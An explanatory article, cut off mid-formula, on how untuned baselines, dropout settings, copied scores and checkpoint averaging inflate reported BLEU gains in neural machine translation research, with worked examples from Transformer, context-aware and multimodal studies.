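# How baseline tuning and checkpoint selection inflate reported gains in neural machine translation

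## How translation systems are scored and compared

Neural machine translation systems are neural networks that learn to translate text from examples of human translation. Researchers usually support a new network design or training method with a single number, the points it gains over an existing system, the baseline, on a shared test set. These are almost always points of BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match a human reference. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% used BLEU and 74.3% used it as the only evidence of quality, with no second metric and no human judges.

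A baseline's score depends not only on its design but also on how long researchers train it, how strongly they regularize it to prevent overfitting, and which checkpoint they evaluate. If these choices favor the new system, part of its lead comes from them rather than from the new idea.

### The model and its recipe

A typical neural translation model has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written. Always choosing the most probable token can produce a bad sentence, so most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and picks the best finished one. In training, the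 model receives source sentences with their human translations, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token of the human translation more probable.

The Transformer is the architecture that most of the later comparisons concern. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it as a replacement for recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, and for convolutional ones, which combine neighbouring words. It relies on attention alone. Each position in the sentence produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors, and the output at a position is a weighted average of the values, with weights that depend on how well its query matches each key:

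Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices of queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. The base model has six such layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, with feed-forward layers between them, for a total of 65 million parameters. A "big" version has 213 million. Training is fast because attention handles all positions of a training sentence at once. On eight GPUs, the base model took 12 hours to train and the big one took three and a half days.

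Two Transformers with identical layers can differ considerably in quality because researchers trained and ran them differently. Here, "recipe" means everything in training and decoding except the architecture. One part of the recipe is dropout, which sets a random share of the network's activations to zero in each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on details of its training data. That share is called the dropout rate. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, and researchers may report one checkpoint or average the parameters of several. The seed is the number that determines a run's random starting parameters and the order of its data, so two runs that differ only in seed produce somewhat different models.

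Vaswani and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 for the base model and 0.3 for the big English-German model. They raised the learning rate for 4,000 steps and then lowered it, averaged the last 5 checkpoints of the base model and the last 20 of the big one, and decoded with a beam size of 4. Hardly any of these choices are specific to attention, and most could also have been applied to a recurrent network.

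### Training, development and test data

Researchers split their text into three sets. The model learns its parameters from the training set. Researchers then compare settings, such as three dropout rates, on a held-out development set and keep the best. They compute the final score on a separate held-out test set, because the winning setting owes part of its win to luck with the development text and its score there is too high. The test score avoids this problem only if no choice depended on it.

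The shared data come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Its organisers release unseen source texts and evaluate the translations that teams submit. For years the main task was news translation, so the test sets have names like newstest2014. For English-German, Vaswani and colleagues trained on the WMT 2014 collection of about 4.5 million sentence pairs, chose settings on newstest2013 and reported results on newstest2014. For English-French, they trained on 36 million pairs and also reported results on newstest2014. The big model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-German and 41.8 on English-French. Later papers used the same test sets and treated these two scores as the ones to beat.

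A score is meaningful only for the test set it was measured on. "Attention Is All You Need" reports that the base Transformer scored 25.8 on newstest2013 and 27.3 on newstest2014. The paper used checkpoint averaging only for the second score, which may explain some of the difference, but the two test sets also contain different texts.

### BLEU

Human judgement is slow and expensive, and developers want to evaluate their systems after every experiment. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) describe BLEU as a cheap substitute based on the idea that the closer a machine's output is to a professional translation, the better it is. BLEU measures closeness by shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

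For each n from 1 to 4, the scoring script counts the n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the reference. It clips the count, so that a word which occurs twice in the reference earns credit at most twice, however often the system repeats it. It adds up these matches over the whole test set and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. The result is the precision pₙ. Precision alone would reward a system that wrote only the few words it was sure of, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty, BP. With c for the total length of the output and r for that of the reference:

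BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

(The original scale ran from 0 to 1, and papers now multiply by 100.)

Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new budget late on Friday evening" and the system writes "passed" for "approved". Nine of its ten words match, as do seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and four of seven quadruples. The product of these four fractions is one quarter, its fourth root is 0.707, and the lengths are equal, so BLEU is 70.7, even though a reader would find nothing wrong with the translation. If the system instead stops after "the council approved the new budget", every n-gram matches, but the output has six words against the reference's ten, so a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 10/6) lowers BLEU to 51.3. On a real test set, the scoring script pools the counts over all sentences before computing precisions,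 so one synonym has little effect on the score.

The early evidence for BLEU was its high correlation with human ratings. On Chinese-English, Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of judges who read only English, but they used only five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. This result shows that BLEU can distinguish a weak system of 2002 from a professional translator. It does not establish that BLEU can rank two good neural systems half a point apart, which is a much finer distinction. Marie and colleagues describe a case where BLEU failed even with a larger gap. Among the Japanese-English entries at WMT 2020, BLEU scored one system 1.1 points above another, but chrF, a metric based on sequences of characters, and the human evaluation both ranked the other system higher.

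That weakness of the metric is separate from the problem of baselines. Even with a perfect measure of translation quality, a new method's reported gain would include any points that came from a better dropout rate.

### The arithmetic of a gain

Write N for the new system's score, P for the baseline's published score, as printed in the paper that introduced it, and R for the score of a re-run baseline, the same architecture trained again by later authors. Then

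N − P = (N − R) + (R − P)

The left side, N − P, is the published gain. If the authors trained the re-run baseline with the new system's recipe and data and scored it the same way, N − R is the controlled gain. The remainder, R − P, is what the old architecture gains from the newer recipe, data handling or scoring.

The re-run may itself be poor. Let R* be the score of the same baseline after its authors have properly tuned it, that is, searched for the settings that suit it. Then

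N − R = (N − R*) + (R* − R)

and only N − R* is a lead over the old architecture at its best.

In a hypothetical example, a published baseline scores 26.0 BLEU and a new system scores 29.0, a gain of 3.0. Someone re-runs the baseline and gets 27.0, so 1.0 of the gain did not come from the new method and 2.0 is left. Tuning that baseline then raises its score to 28.5, which cuts the new system's lead to 0.5, a sixth of the published gain.

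Both equations are true by definition, so they do not prove that the method causes a gain of N − R* points. Each score comes from particular runs and would shift a little with another seed. The effects of methods and recipes are also not necessarily additive. A new technique against overfitting may greatly improve a network with no dropout but do nothing for one that already has enough. If the new system has not been trained with the better recipe, N − R* may understate the method's benefit. R − P can also be negative, when a bug or missing detail makes the re-run score lower than the published result. The new system's gain then looks larger against the re-run baseline than against the published score.

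Three different faults hide in these differences, and they need different repairs.

The simplest method is to compare a new system with an old published score, which includes R − P in the claimed gain. This is tempting because it takes no extra work, and nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 in the survey by Marie and colleagues compared their results with copied scores. Vaswani and colleagues did the same when they claimed that the Transformer improved English-German translation by "over 2 BLEU", comparing its 28.4 with the 26.36 reported for an ensemble of convolutional models. Much of that gain may well be due to attention, but the paper doesn't re-run the older model to show how much. Published scores can also be inconsistent. The same paper gives the big model's English-French result as 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the text. Scoring scripts also split text into words differently,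 which makes published scores harder to compare.

Re-running the baseline without tuning it is harder to spot, because the comparison appears sound when both systems use the same code, data and script. But the baseline's settings come from the original paper or a toolkit's defaults, perhaps chosen for a different model size or amount of data, so the claimed gain still includes R* − R. If the new system also uses those settings, the error can go in either direction, depending on which system would have gained more from tuning.

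Tuning only the new system biases the comparison in its favor. A group that invents a method tries dozens of configurations while getting it to work, but runs the baseline only once. In the invented example, suppose the new system scored 27.5 before tuning. It was then 0.5 points ahead of the untuned baseline's 27.0, and the other 1.5 points of the gain came from tuning. Giving both systems the same settings does not remove this bias if the group chose those settings because they suited the new system. Both systems need the same tuning budget, measured by the number of configurations tried or the amount of computation used to find good settings for each.

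### WMT now, and why the 2014 sets still matter

WMT has moved far from newstest2014. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and the systems translated whole documents instead of single sentences. Most participants built on large language models, and the best system overall was Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers create a new test set from recent texts every year to limit overlap with the models' training data, a safeguard that newstest2014 lacks because it has been public since 2014.

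Human judges decide the official WMT25 ranking. Automatic scores now come largely from learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and these scores can also be inflated. When the organisers released an automatic ranking before the human one, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that it might favour systems that generate many candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. The human evaluation supported the concern about the automatic ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but the judges placed it considerably lower than the top systems.

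For 2026, WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary ranking and planned for people to evaluate every entry except broken outliers. To make that affordable, annotators spend more of their effort on the leading systems. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) work out this approach mathematically in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. Ten of the language pairs had no human reference, so BLEU could be computed for them only against a machine-made one. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built such references and entered them in the task as if they were a system. Their analysis shows that human scores also depend on how they are averaged. The entry ranked thirteenth of 44 when scores were averaged over text segments, and twentieth when they were averaged within documents first.

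A system's recipe can now also include steps that come after training. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which a language model generates a pool of candidate translations and language models then judge them in pairs until one wins. The choices that affect this entry's score are the post-training ones about prompts and selection.

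When all entrants in a shared task translate the same new text and are evaluated the same way, their systems can be compared without relying on copied scores. But the entrants differ in data, model size, training recipe and technique all at once, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

The 2014 test sets remain the main record of whether a change to the Transformer from 2018 or 2019 helped. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 task includes English-French, and the 2025 task scored English-German only automatically, so the newer results do not supersede the old ones for these language pairs. Claims of improvement from that period are usually stated in BLEU on newstest2014, against a baseline from the 2017 paper or a re-run of it. They are also unusually easy to check, because the data are public and other groups can retrain a base model in 12 hours on eight GPUs.

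## Dropout: how much one setting moves the baseline

Adjusting the dropout rate alone can change a Transformer's score more than a new architecture does. In the experiments below, which used training sets of up to two million sentence pairs, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 added 0.4 to 4.3 BLEU to an otherwise unchanged model.

### How dropout works

Dropout adds noise during training to limit overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training set while its translations of new sentences get worse. It sets each activation (a number that one layer passes to the next) to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average the same. At a rate of 0.3, an activation of 2.0 becomes 0 with probability 0.3 and about 2.86 otherwise, which still averages 2.0. When the trained model translates, dropout is off and activations pass through unchanged.

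Since any activation may vanish at any step, training favours networks that spread information over many of them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *UniDrop*, make this more exact. They write dropout as multiplying each activation hⱼ by 1 + ξⱼ, where ξⱼ is −1 with probability p and p/(1 − p) otherwise. This random number has a mean of zero and a variance of p/(1 − p). If L is the training loss without dropout, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

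expected loss ≈ L + [p / (2(1 − p))] × Σⱼ hⱼ² × ∂²L/∂hⱼ²

The first-order term disappears because the noise averages to zero. The second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves when an activation changes, so dropout adds a penalty on networks whose predictions depend delicately on single activations. The factor in front of the sum is 0.056 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.214 at 0.3, so the step from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the penalty almost four times as heavy. (The expansion assumes small disturbances, and zeroing an activation is not a small one, so these figures are only a guide.)

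Too much noise also stops the network from learning real regularities. The best dropout rate balances this harm against the reduction in overfitting, and it depends on the model and the data. A large network trained on few sentences overfits easily and needs a high rate, while one trained on tens of millions of sentences has much less to gain from the noise. A rate that suited one dataset may therefore be badly wrong for another.

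In the Transformer, Vaswani and colleagues apply dropout to the output of every sub-layer before adding it to that sub-layer's input. They also apply it to the sum of the token and position embeddings in both the encoder and the decoder. The base model has six encoder layers with two sub-layers each and six decoder layers with three each, so the same dropout rate applies in 32 places. Toolkits also offer separate rates for the attention weights and for the inside of the feed-forward layers, which matter for UniDrop.

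### The original Transformer's rates

"Attention Is All You Need" reports results for the base English-German model at three dropout rates. On newstest2013, the model scored 24.6 BLEU with no dropout, 25.8 at the usual rate of 0.1, and 25.5 at 0.2. Removing dropout lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than the 0.9 points lost by replacing the model's eight attention heads (parallel attention operations) with one, and twice the 0.6-point gap between the big and base models on the same text. The 0.3-point difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is less certain, since another random seed could change a score by a similar amount. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference translation, was nearly the same at both rates, 4.92 and 4.95.

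Vaswani and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.3 for the big model only on English-German. On English-French, which had eight times as much data, they used 0.1, which fits the expectation that more data requires less dropout. The paper gives no scores for the big model at other rates, so how much this choice helped is unknown. But they did not treat the dropout rate as a fixed part of the architecture they invented. A later group that copies the base model's 0.1 onto a dataset of 200,000 sentences is using a rate chosen for over twenty times as much text.

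### Small training sets

Araabi and Monz (2020), in *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect of that habit. They took transcribed TED talks in German and English and cut the training set to sizes from 5,000 to 165,000 sentence pairs. They then tuned one setting at a time, keeping the best value before moving on to the next. For dropout they tried 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.3 worked best at every size. They also worked out a sequence of changes on the smallest set and applied it to all of them. In that sequence, raising dropout from 0.1 to 0.3 added an average over three runs of 1.4 BLEU with 5,000 pairs, 4.3 with 10,000, 2.9 with 20,000, 3.1 with 40,000, 2.3 with 80,000 and 1.1 with 165,000.

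From 10,000 pairs upward, the benefit mostly shrinks as the data grow. Tuning all the settings for each data size raised the score by as much as 7.3 points. When the model trained on 165,000 pairs used the full set of changes chosen for 5,000, it scored 32.6, only 0.5 above the default. With settings chosen for its own data, it scored 35.2. A baseline can therefore still be weak if it was tuned on a different amount of data.

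Tuning can even change which architecture performs better. Araabi and Monz compared the Transformer with a recurrent network on the same data. With default settings, the Transformer was much better when data were very scarce. After they tuned both, it beat the recurrent network only with more than 20,000 sentence pairs.

The recurrent network came from *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019), which revisited an older comparison. Koehn and Knowles had found in 2017 that neural systems needed about 100 million words of training text to overtake phrase-based translation, an earlier statistical method that builds translations from stored phrases. Sennrich and Zhang repeated the comparison with 100,000 words of German-English. The phrase-based system scored 15.9 BLEU, a neural system with the old settings scored 0.0, and their tuned neural system scored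 16.6. Stronger dropout, which removed whole words at a rate of 0.3 and other units at 0.5, raised the neural score by 3.5 points, from 12.4 to 15.9. A smaller vocabulary of word pieces added 4.9 points.

They also tested a published method, the lexical model, on the baseline before and after this tuning. It is a small extra network that helps the system translate individual words. Adding it before the stronger dropout raised the score from 12.4 to 13.0, while adding it to the fully tuned system lowered the score from 16.6 to 16.1. This is only weak evidence that the gain disappears once the baseline is strong, because the standard deviations over three runs were between 0.3 and 0.5 for three of these four scores, about as large as the differences. On the full training set of 3.2 million words the pattern was the opposite, with the lexical model lowering the score by 0.2 points before the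 tuning and raising it by 0.5 after. The 3.5-point gain from dropout is much larger than this noise.

### New kinds of dropout

The choice of baseline can triple the reported gain from a new kind of dropout. *DropAttention* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies dropout to the attention weights to keep the model from relying on one or two words of the sentence. One version removes individual weights, and another removes a position in the sentence for every query at once. Both can remove several neighbouring positions together, and both rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.

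Lin and colleagues trained the base Transformer on 4.5 million English-German pairs and tested it on newstest2014:

| Dropout used | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.42 |
| DropAttention only | 26.3 |
| Standard dropout only | 27.3 |
| Both | 28.32 |

The full system gains 2.9 points over a model with no dropout, but only 1.0 over one with standard dropout. Only the smaller figure, which Lin and colleagues do report, measures what DropAttention adds to the Transformer people actually use. On its own, DropAttention scores a full point lower than standard dropout.

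Lin and colleagues tried twelve versions of DropAttention, varying the rate, the number of neighbouring positions and what to remove. All twelve beat 27.3, with scores from 27.87 to 28.32 and a mean of 28.0. That consistency is good evidence for the method, but the average gain is 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 of the 1.0 gain comes from reporting the best of twelve. If they chose that version by its score on newstest2014, the 28.32 is somewhat too high, for the same reason that development scores are.

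The baseline's 27.3 is exactly the score that Vaswani and colleagues published for the base model on newstest2014. Lin and colleagues say that they used a re-implementation of the Transformer in the fairseq toolkit with the original configuration, but not whether they measured the 27.3 themselves or copied it. A re-run could have produced the same score. The 25.42 must come from a new run, because the 2017 paper tested the model without dropout only on newstest2013. If the 27.3 is copied, the gain of 1.0 also includes whatever effect fairseq and the newer recipe would have had on the standard Transformer's score.

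In the 2017 ablation, which used the same amount of English-German data, raising the base model's dropout rate to 0.2 did not help. This suggests that the combined system's gain does not come simply from added noise, which a higher standard rate would also have provided.

UniDrop raises the question of whether the baseline was tuned as carefully as the new system. Wu and colleagues combine existing and new kinds of dropout: four act on activations at different points in the network, one skips whole decoder layers, and one deletes words from the input. They tested the combination on TED talks in eight translation directions, with roughly 170,000 sentence pairs each, and averaged three runs. The mean score rose from 33.25 to 34.77. The largest gain was on German-English, from 34.84 to 36.88.

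Wu and colleagues tuned UniDrop's dropout rates on the German-English development set, trying values from 0.1 to 0.4. They kept the baseline at the toolkit's default of 0.3 and report no search for a better rate. UniDrop therefore got more tuning than the baseline, though this probably mattered less than one might fear. The default comes from a configuration made for this dataset, and Araabi and Monz also found 0.3 best on nearly the same German-English data. UniDrop still gained 1.4 points on average in the seven directions for which Wu and colleagues did no separate tuning.

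The baseline was also weaker because it left out dropout on the attention weights and inside the feed-forward layers, both existing options in the standard model. Turning on those two raised the German-English score from 34.84 to 35.46. They therefore account for 0.6 of UniDrop's 2.0-point gain, leaving 1.4 points for the rest of the method. Araabi and Monz, using a wider network, found no benefit from either option on their largest training set, so the 0.6-point gain may not carry over to other configurations.

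The score of 35.46 is also higher than three of the published scores that Wu and colleagues list for this test: 35.18 for an adversarial training method, 35.20 for an architecture built on dynamic convolutions and 35.40 for a redesigned Transformer layer called Macaron. Those scores come from other papers with other recipes, and each method might improve by the same amount with the same two settings. But a reader who saw only the published scores would conclude that all three methods improve on the Transformer, even though two existing settings were enough to move the Transformer past them.

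### Context-aware translation

The methods so far were explicitly about dropout. Methods that have a different purpose but accidentally act like dropout are a harder case. Li and colleagues argued that a whole line of work on translating documents has this problem.

Most translation models of the 2010s translated each sentence in isolation, so they lacked the information needed to translate some words. The English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun is often in an earlier sentence. Context-aware models therefore also take neighbouring sentences as input. The simplest design joins the previous sentence to the current one and feeds both to an ordinary model. A multi-encoder model instead uses a separate encoder for the context. Several papers reported BLEU gains from multi-encoder models, usually on small datasets, because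 large collections of translated documents were rare.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, tested whether context was responsible, using two designs. In the "Outside" design, the source sentence's vectors attend to the context before the decoder receives them, and a gate, a learned weight between 0 and 1, sets how much of the result to mix in. In the "Inside" design, the decoder attends to both encoders separately and a gate combines the results. They trained each design with three kinds of context: the real previous sentence, words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a single sentence that never changed. A model that gains by understanding the context should lose its advantage with the random words or the fixed sentence.

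They ran every experiment at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 on four language pairs. Chinese-English and French-English had a little over 200,000 training sentences each, English-German had 329,000 and English-Russian had 2 million. The table gives the sentence-level baseline's BLEU and the Inside model's lead over it.

| Language pair | Baseline at 0.1 | Baseline at 0.3 | Lead with real context, 0.1 | Lead with real context, 0.3 | Lead with random words, 0.1 | Lead with random words, 0.3 |
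|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | 18.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| French-English | 36.5 | 36.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| English-German | 28.9 | 30.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| English-Russian | 30.3 | 31.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The effect is most striking on Chinese-English, where more dropout lifts the baseline by 1.7 points and the context model's lead falls from 1.4 to 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude generally that the gaps "decrease significantly" at the higher rate, but their results support this on only two of the four language pairs. The context model's lead stays at 0.8 on English-German and grows from 0.3 to 0.6 on French-English. The Outside model's lead likewise shrinks on Chinese-English and English-Russian, stays at 0.5 on English-German and rises from 0.3 to 0.5 on French-English.

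On all four datasets, the baseline with a dropout rate of 0.3 scores between 0.1 and 0.8 BLEU points higher than either context model at 0.1. Raising the baseline's dropout rate therefore improves BLEU more on these datasets than adding a context encoder does. A paper could have made either the baseline or a context model win by using the higher rate for that system only.

The argument that context is irrelevant depends more on the comparison with random words. Across the two designs, two rates and four pairs, random words score higher than the real context sentence in eight of sixteen comparisons, lower in four and the same in four. On average, the random words are ahead by less than 0.1 BLEU. The fixed sentence does about as well. This result does not depend on the baseline, since the networks Li and colleagues compare here differ only in the text fed to the context encoder.

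Li and colleagues propose that the context encoder works as a noise generator, disturbing the main encoder's output during training much as dropout does. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In the first, on English-German, they switched the context encoder off after training. The Inside model trained on real context scored 31.0 either way, and the Outside model rose from 30.7 to 31.1, so any gains were in the sentence-level part of the models. In the second, they removed the context encoder and added random Gaussian noise to the main encoder's output. At a dropout rate of 0.3, this beat the baseline by 0.2 to 0.7 points and matched or slightly exceeded the Outside model on every pair. Adding real context to the noise gave no further improvement.

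### Did the context models simply train longer?

Longer training, rather than noise, may explain some of the context models' lead, and Li and colleagues do not rule this out. They first trained a sentence-level Transformer, then added the context encoder and continued training. They do not say whether the baseline received the same number of extra updates, which could have helped it as well.

The order of training mattered. On English-German at the lower dropout rate, an Outside model with a six-layer context encoder scored 28.5 when trained in one stage, 0.4 below the baseline's 28.9, and 29.6 when trained in two. If the second stage improved the sentence-level part by giving it more training, we would also expect the model to keep its score after losing its context encoder.

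Extra updates are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues also trained a one-stage version in which the context encoder shared most of its parameters with the main encoder, and it reached 29.3, still 0.4 above the baseline. The missing control is a plain sentence-level model that continues training for as long as the second stage lasts. Without it, the leads over the baseline in the table are upper limits on what the context encoder contributes, whether as context or as noise. The comparison between real and random context doesn't have this problem, because both kinds of model went through both stages.

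### A stronger baseline on the same data

*When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?* (Kim, Tran and Ney, 2019) had already reported a similar test, with a result more damaging to the context models. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the best multi-encoder design scored higher than the sentence-level baseline, by 1.1 BLEU on English-Italian and 1.4 on English-German. At a dropout rate of 0.3, it scored lower than the baseline, by 0.2 BLEU on English-Italian and 0.3 on English-German. The paper also reports a much stronger English-German baseline, trained on all the data of the WMT 2019 task. This baseline scored 40.2 BLEU without document-level context and 39.9 with it.

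The two studies overlap on English-German, where both used the same 329,000 training sentences and, apparently, the same test set. At a dropout rate of 0.1, both baselines score 28.9. At 0.3, Li and colleagues report 30.2 and Kim and colleagues 32.3. The toolkits, learning-rate schedules and stopping rules differed, and perhaps the scoring did too, so it is hard to say what caused the 2.1-point gap. But the gap suggests that the English-German baseline of Li and colleagues was still well short of its best. None of Li and colleagues' context models scored above 31.3 on this pair, a point less than Kim and colleagues' sentence-level model. So although English-German is the pair on which the context models' lead did not shrink, it is weak evidence that the lead would survive a good baseline.

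Kim and colleagues also had native-level speakers examine the 1,625 test sentences on which the context model's output needed fewer edits than the baseline's to match the reference. Only 7.5% showed an improvement that the context could explain, such as a correct verb form for a person named in the previous sentence or a word choice that fit the topic. The share was 23% for the Italian translations of TED talks and 3% for the German translations of news. The low overall figure suggests that context rarely helped, but it slightly overstates the case. Any two separately trained models differ on many sentences by chance, and each will be better on some of them, so most of the improvements would have no explanation in the context even if it helped with a few.

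Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Making the Most of Context in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a model that combines each sentence with information from the whole document and beats Transformer baselines by up to 2.1 BLEU. They argue that earlier models did not use the wider context properly, and that context helps well beyond the neighbouring two or three sentences. A gain of 2.1 is larger than any lead in Li's table but smaller than the 2.3 and 3.4 points that Kim and colleagues added to their two baselines by changing the dropout rate, so we can't interpret it without knowing how well regularized the Transformer baselines were.

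### What BLEU does not measure

Defenders of context-aware translation can accept these BLEU results and still object that BLEU is the wrong test. Few words in a document depend on an earlier sentence, so a model could translate every pronoun correctly and gain only a fraction of a point, even though a reader would notice the difference at once.

*Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for this. Its test set has 12,000 English sentences containing "it", each with a correct German translation and two with the wrong pronoun. Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct translation the highest probability. A sentence-level model scored 43%, a model that also received the previous German sentence scored 57%, and one that received the previous sentence in both languages scored 61%. Their BLEU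 scores on an ordinary test set were 26.4, 26.6 and 26.9. Pretraining on 82 million sentence pairs widened the contrast. Pronoun accuracy rose from 47% without context to 77% and 80% with it, while BLEU went from 35.1 to 35.2 and 34.5.

So context can make a large difference that barely shows up in BLEU. The test is limited, though, because choosing between three ready-made translations is easier than producing the right one. On French, where the comparable test is much smaller, context also improved pronouns, but it did little for the consistent translation of repeated words (lexical cohesion) until the model was pretrained.

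The successful systems joined the context to the current sentence and used a single encoder, so their results do not vindicate the multi-encoder models that Li and colleagues criticised. When Fernandes and colleagues trained a multi-encoder model, it scored 42.9% on the German pronouns, the same as the model with no context. Its BLEU was still 0.3 higher than the baseline's, which is the pattern one would expect from an encoder that supplies noise. They raised its pronoun accuracy to 48% by hiding random words of the current sentence during training, to make the model rely more on the context.

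Word dropout can also make a comparison with the baseline misleading, a problem Fernandes and colleagues avoided by training their sentence-level baseline with it too. Hiding a tenth of the words raised the German score of the model with both kinds of context from 26.9 to 27.7, which is a gain of 1.4 over the plain baseline's 26.4. Word dropout also raised the baseline to 27.3, so the gain from context at equal dropout is 0.5.

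Two features of Li's experiments may have made context look less useful than it is. The models received only the previous source sentence, but a German pronoun depends on the gender of the German noun. Fernandes and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to the correct translation with and without context. By this measure, their models used earlier target sentences more than earlier source sentences, and the pretrained model hardly used the source sentences at all. Li's context encoders may also have been undertrained. *Divide and Rule*, a paper on pre-training such encoders, points out that few words need context, so the encoder gets little signal to learn from. Its remedy is to split sentences in two, so that the second half often depends on words in the first. If this is right, random words did as well as real context because the encoder never learned to use context, and a better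 training method could change the result. Systems built on large language models, like most of those in the 2025 WMT task, no longer need a separate context encoder, but a gain in BLEU still doesn't show that they use the earlier sentences.

### Images as noise

The same dispute arose over multimodal translation, in which a model receives a picture and the sentence describing it. The neglected setting was the size of the baseline. The usual dataset, Multi30k, has 29,000 training sentences. A different group, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), trained text-only Transformers of three sizes for English-German in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*. The base model, with 49 million parameters, scored 38.3 BLEU, a smaller one scored 39.7, and a tiny one with 2.6 million parameters scored 41.0. They held dropout at 0.3, but shrinking the network also limits overfitting.

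Two earlier systems that use images had published scores of 39.8 and 39.7, about 1.5 points above the base Transformer and more than a point below the tiny one. Wu, Kong and colleagues then rebuilt three other image systems and two of their own on the tiny model. The best scored 42.0, 0.9 points above the text-only baseline, and one scored slightly below it.

The images did not produce even that small lead. Their best system multiplies the image information by a learned gate and adds the result to the text. The gate started above 0.5 and fell to nearly zero during training, so the finished model translated from text alone. With random numbers in place of the image features, three systems beat the text-only baseline in 13 of 18 comparisons, compared with 14 of 18 with real images. Carefully tuning weight decay, another standard method for reducing overfitting, made the text-only model perform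 as well as the systems that used images.

The images did help when the text was incomplete. Wu, Kong and colleagues masked the words in the source sentences that the pictures might illustrate, about 45% of all tokens. Their text-only model then scored 11.4 BLEU, and their best model with images scored 16.7. The same model scored 12.1 with random numbers in place of the images. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, had earlier found that models use pictures when part of the source text is missing. They attributed the impression that models don't use pictures to the dataset, whose sentences are so short and simple that the text is nearly always enough.

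## Checkpoint averaging: what it does and how much it adds

In checkpoint averaging, researchers average the parameters of several checkpoints from one training run and evaluate the result as an ordinary model. This takes minutes and needs no further training. It usually adds a few tenths of a BLEU point to a Transformer, but it added more than 1.5 points to an older recurrent model. If researchers average checkpoints for the new model but not for the baseline, the reported gain includes the improvement from averaging.

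### The procedure

Gao, Herold and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Checkpoint Averaging for Neural Machine Translation*, write the averaged model as a weighted sum over a chosen set S of K checkpoints:

θ̂ = Σₖ∈S wₖ θₖ

Here θₖ is the list of all parameters in checkpoint k. In the plain case, every weight wₖ is 1/K. If a model has two parameters and three of its checkpoints are (1.6, −0.3), (2.5, 0.1) and (2.2, −0.1), their average is (2.1, −0.1). The averaging script does the same for every parameter of a real model. The averaged model is the same size as a single checkpoint and runs at the same speed.

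### Why the mean tends to beat its parts

The optimiser computes each parameter update from a small batch of sentences, so the updates differ slightly from batch to batch. Late in training, these differences make the parameters fluctuate around a good setting. Averaging the checkpoints cancels errors in opposite directions.

Suppose that in the example above the loss depends only on the first parameter, θ, and equals (θ − 2)². The three checkpoints have losses of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.04. The averaged model has θ = 2.1 and a loss of 0.01, which is lower than all three.

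Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. Near the best parameters θ*, the loss is roughly L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the checkpoint's error, θ − θ*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The averaged model then has a lower loss than its checkpoints have on average if

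Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ < (K − 1) Σᵢ δᵢᵀHδᵢ

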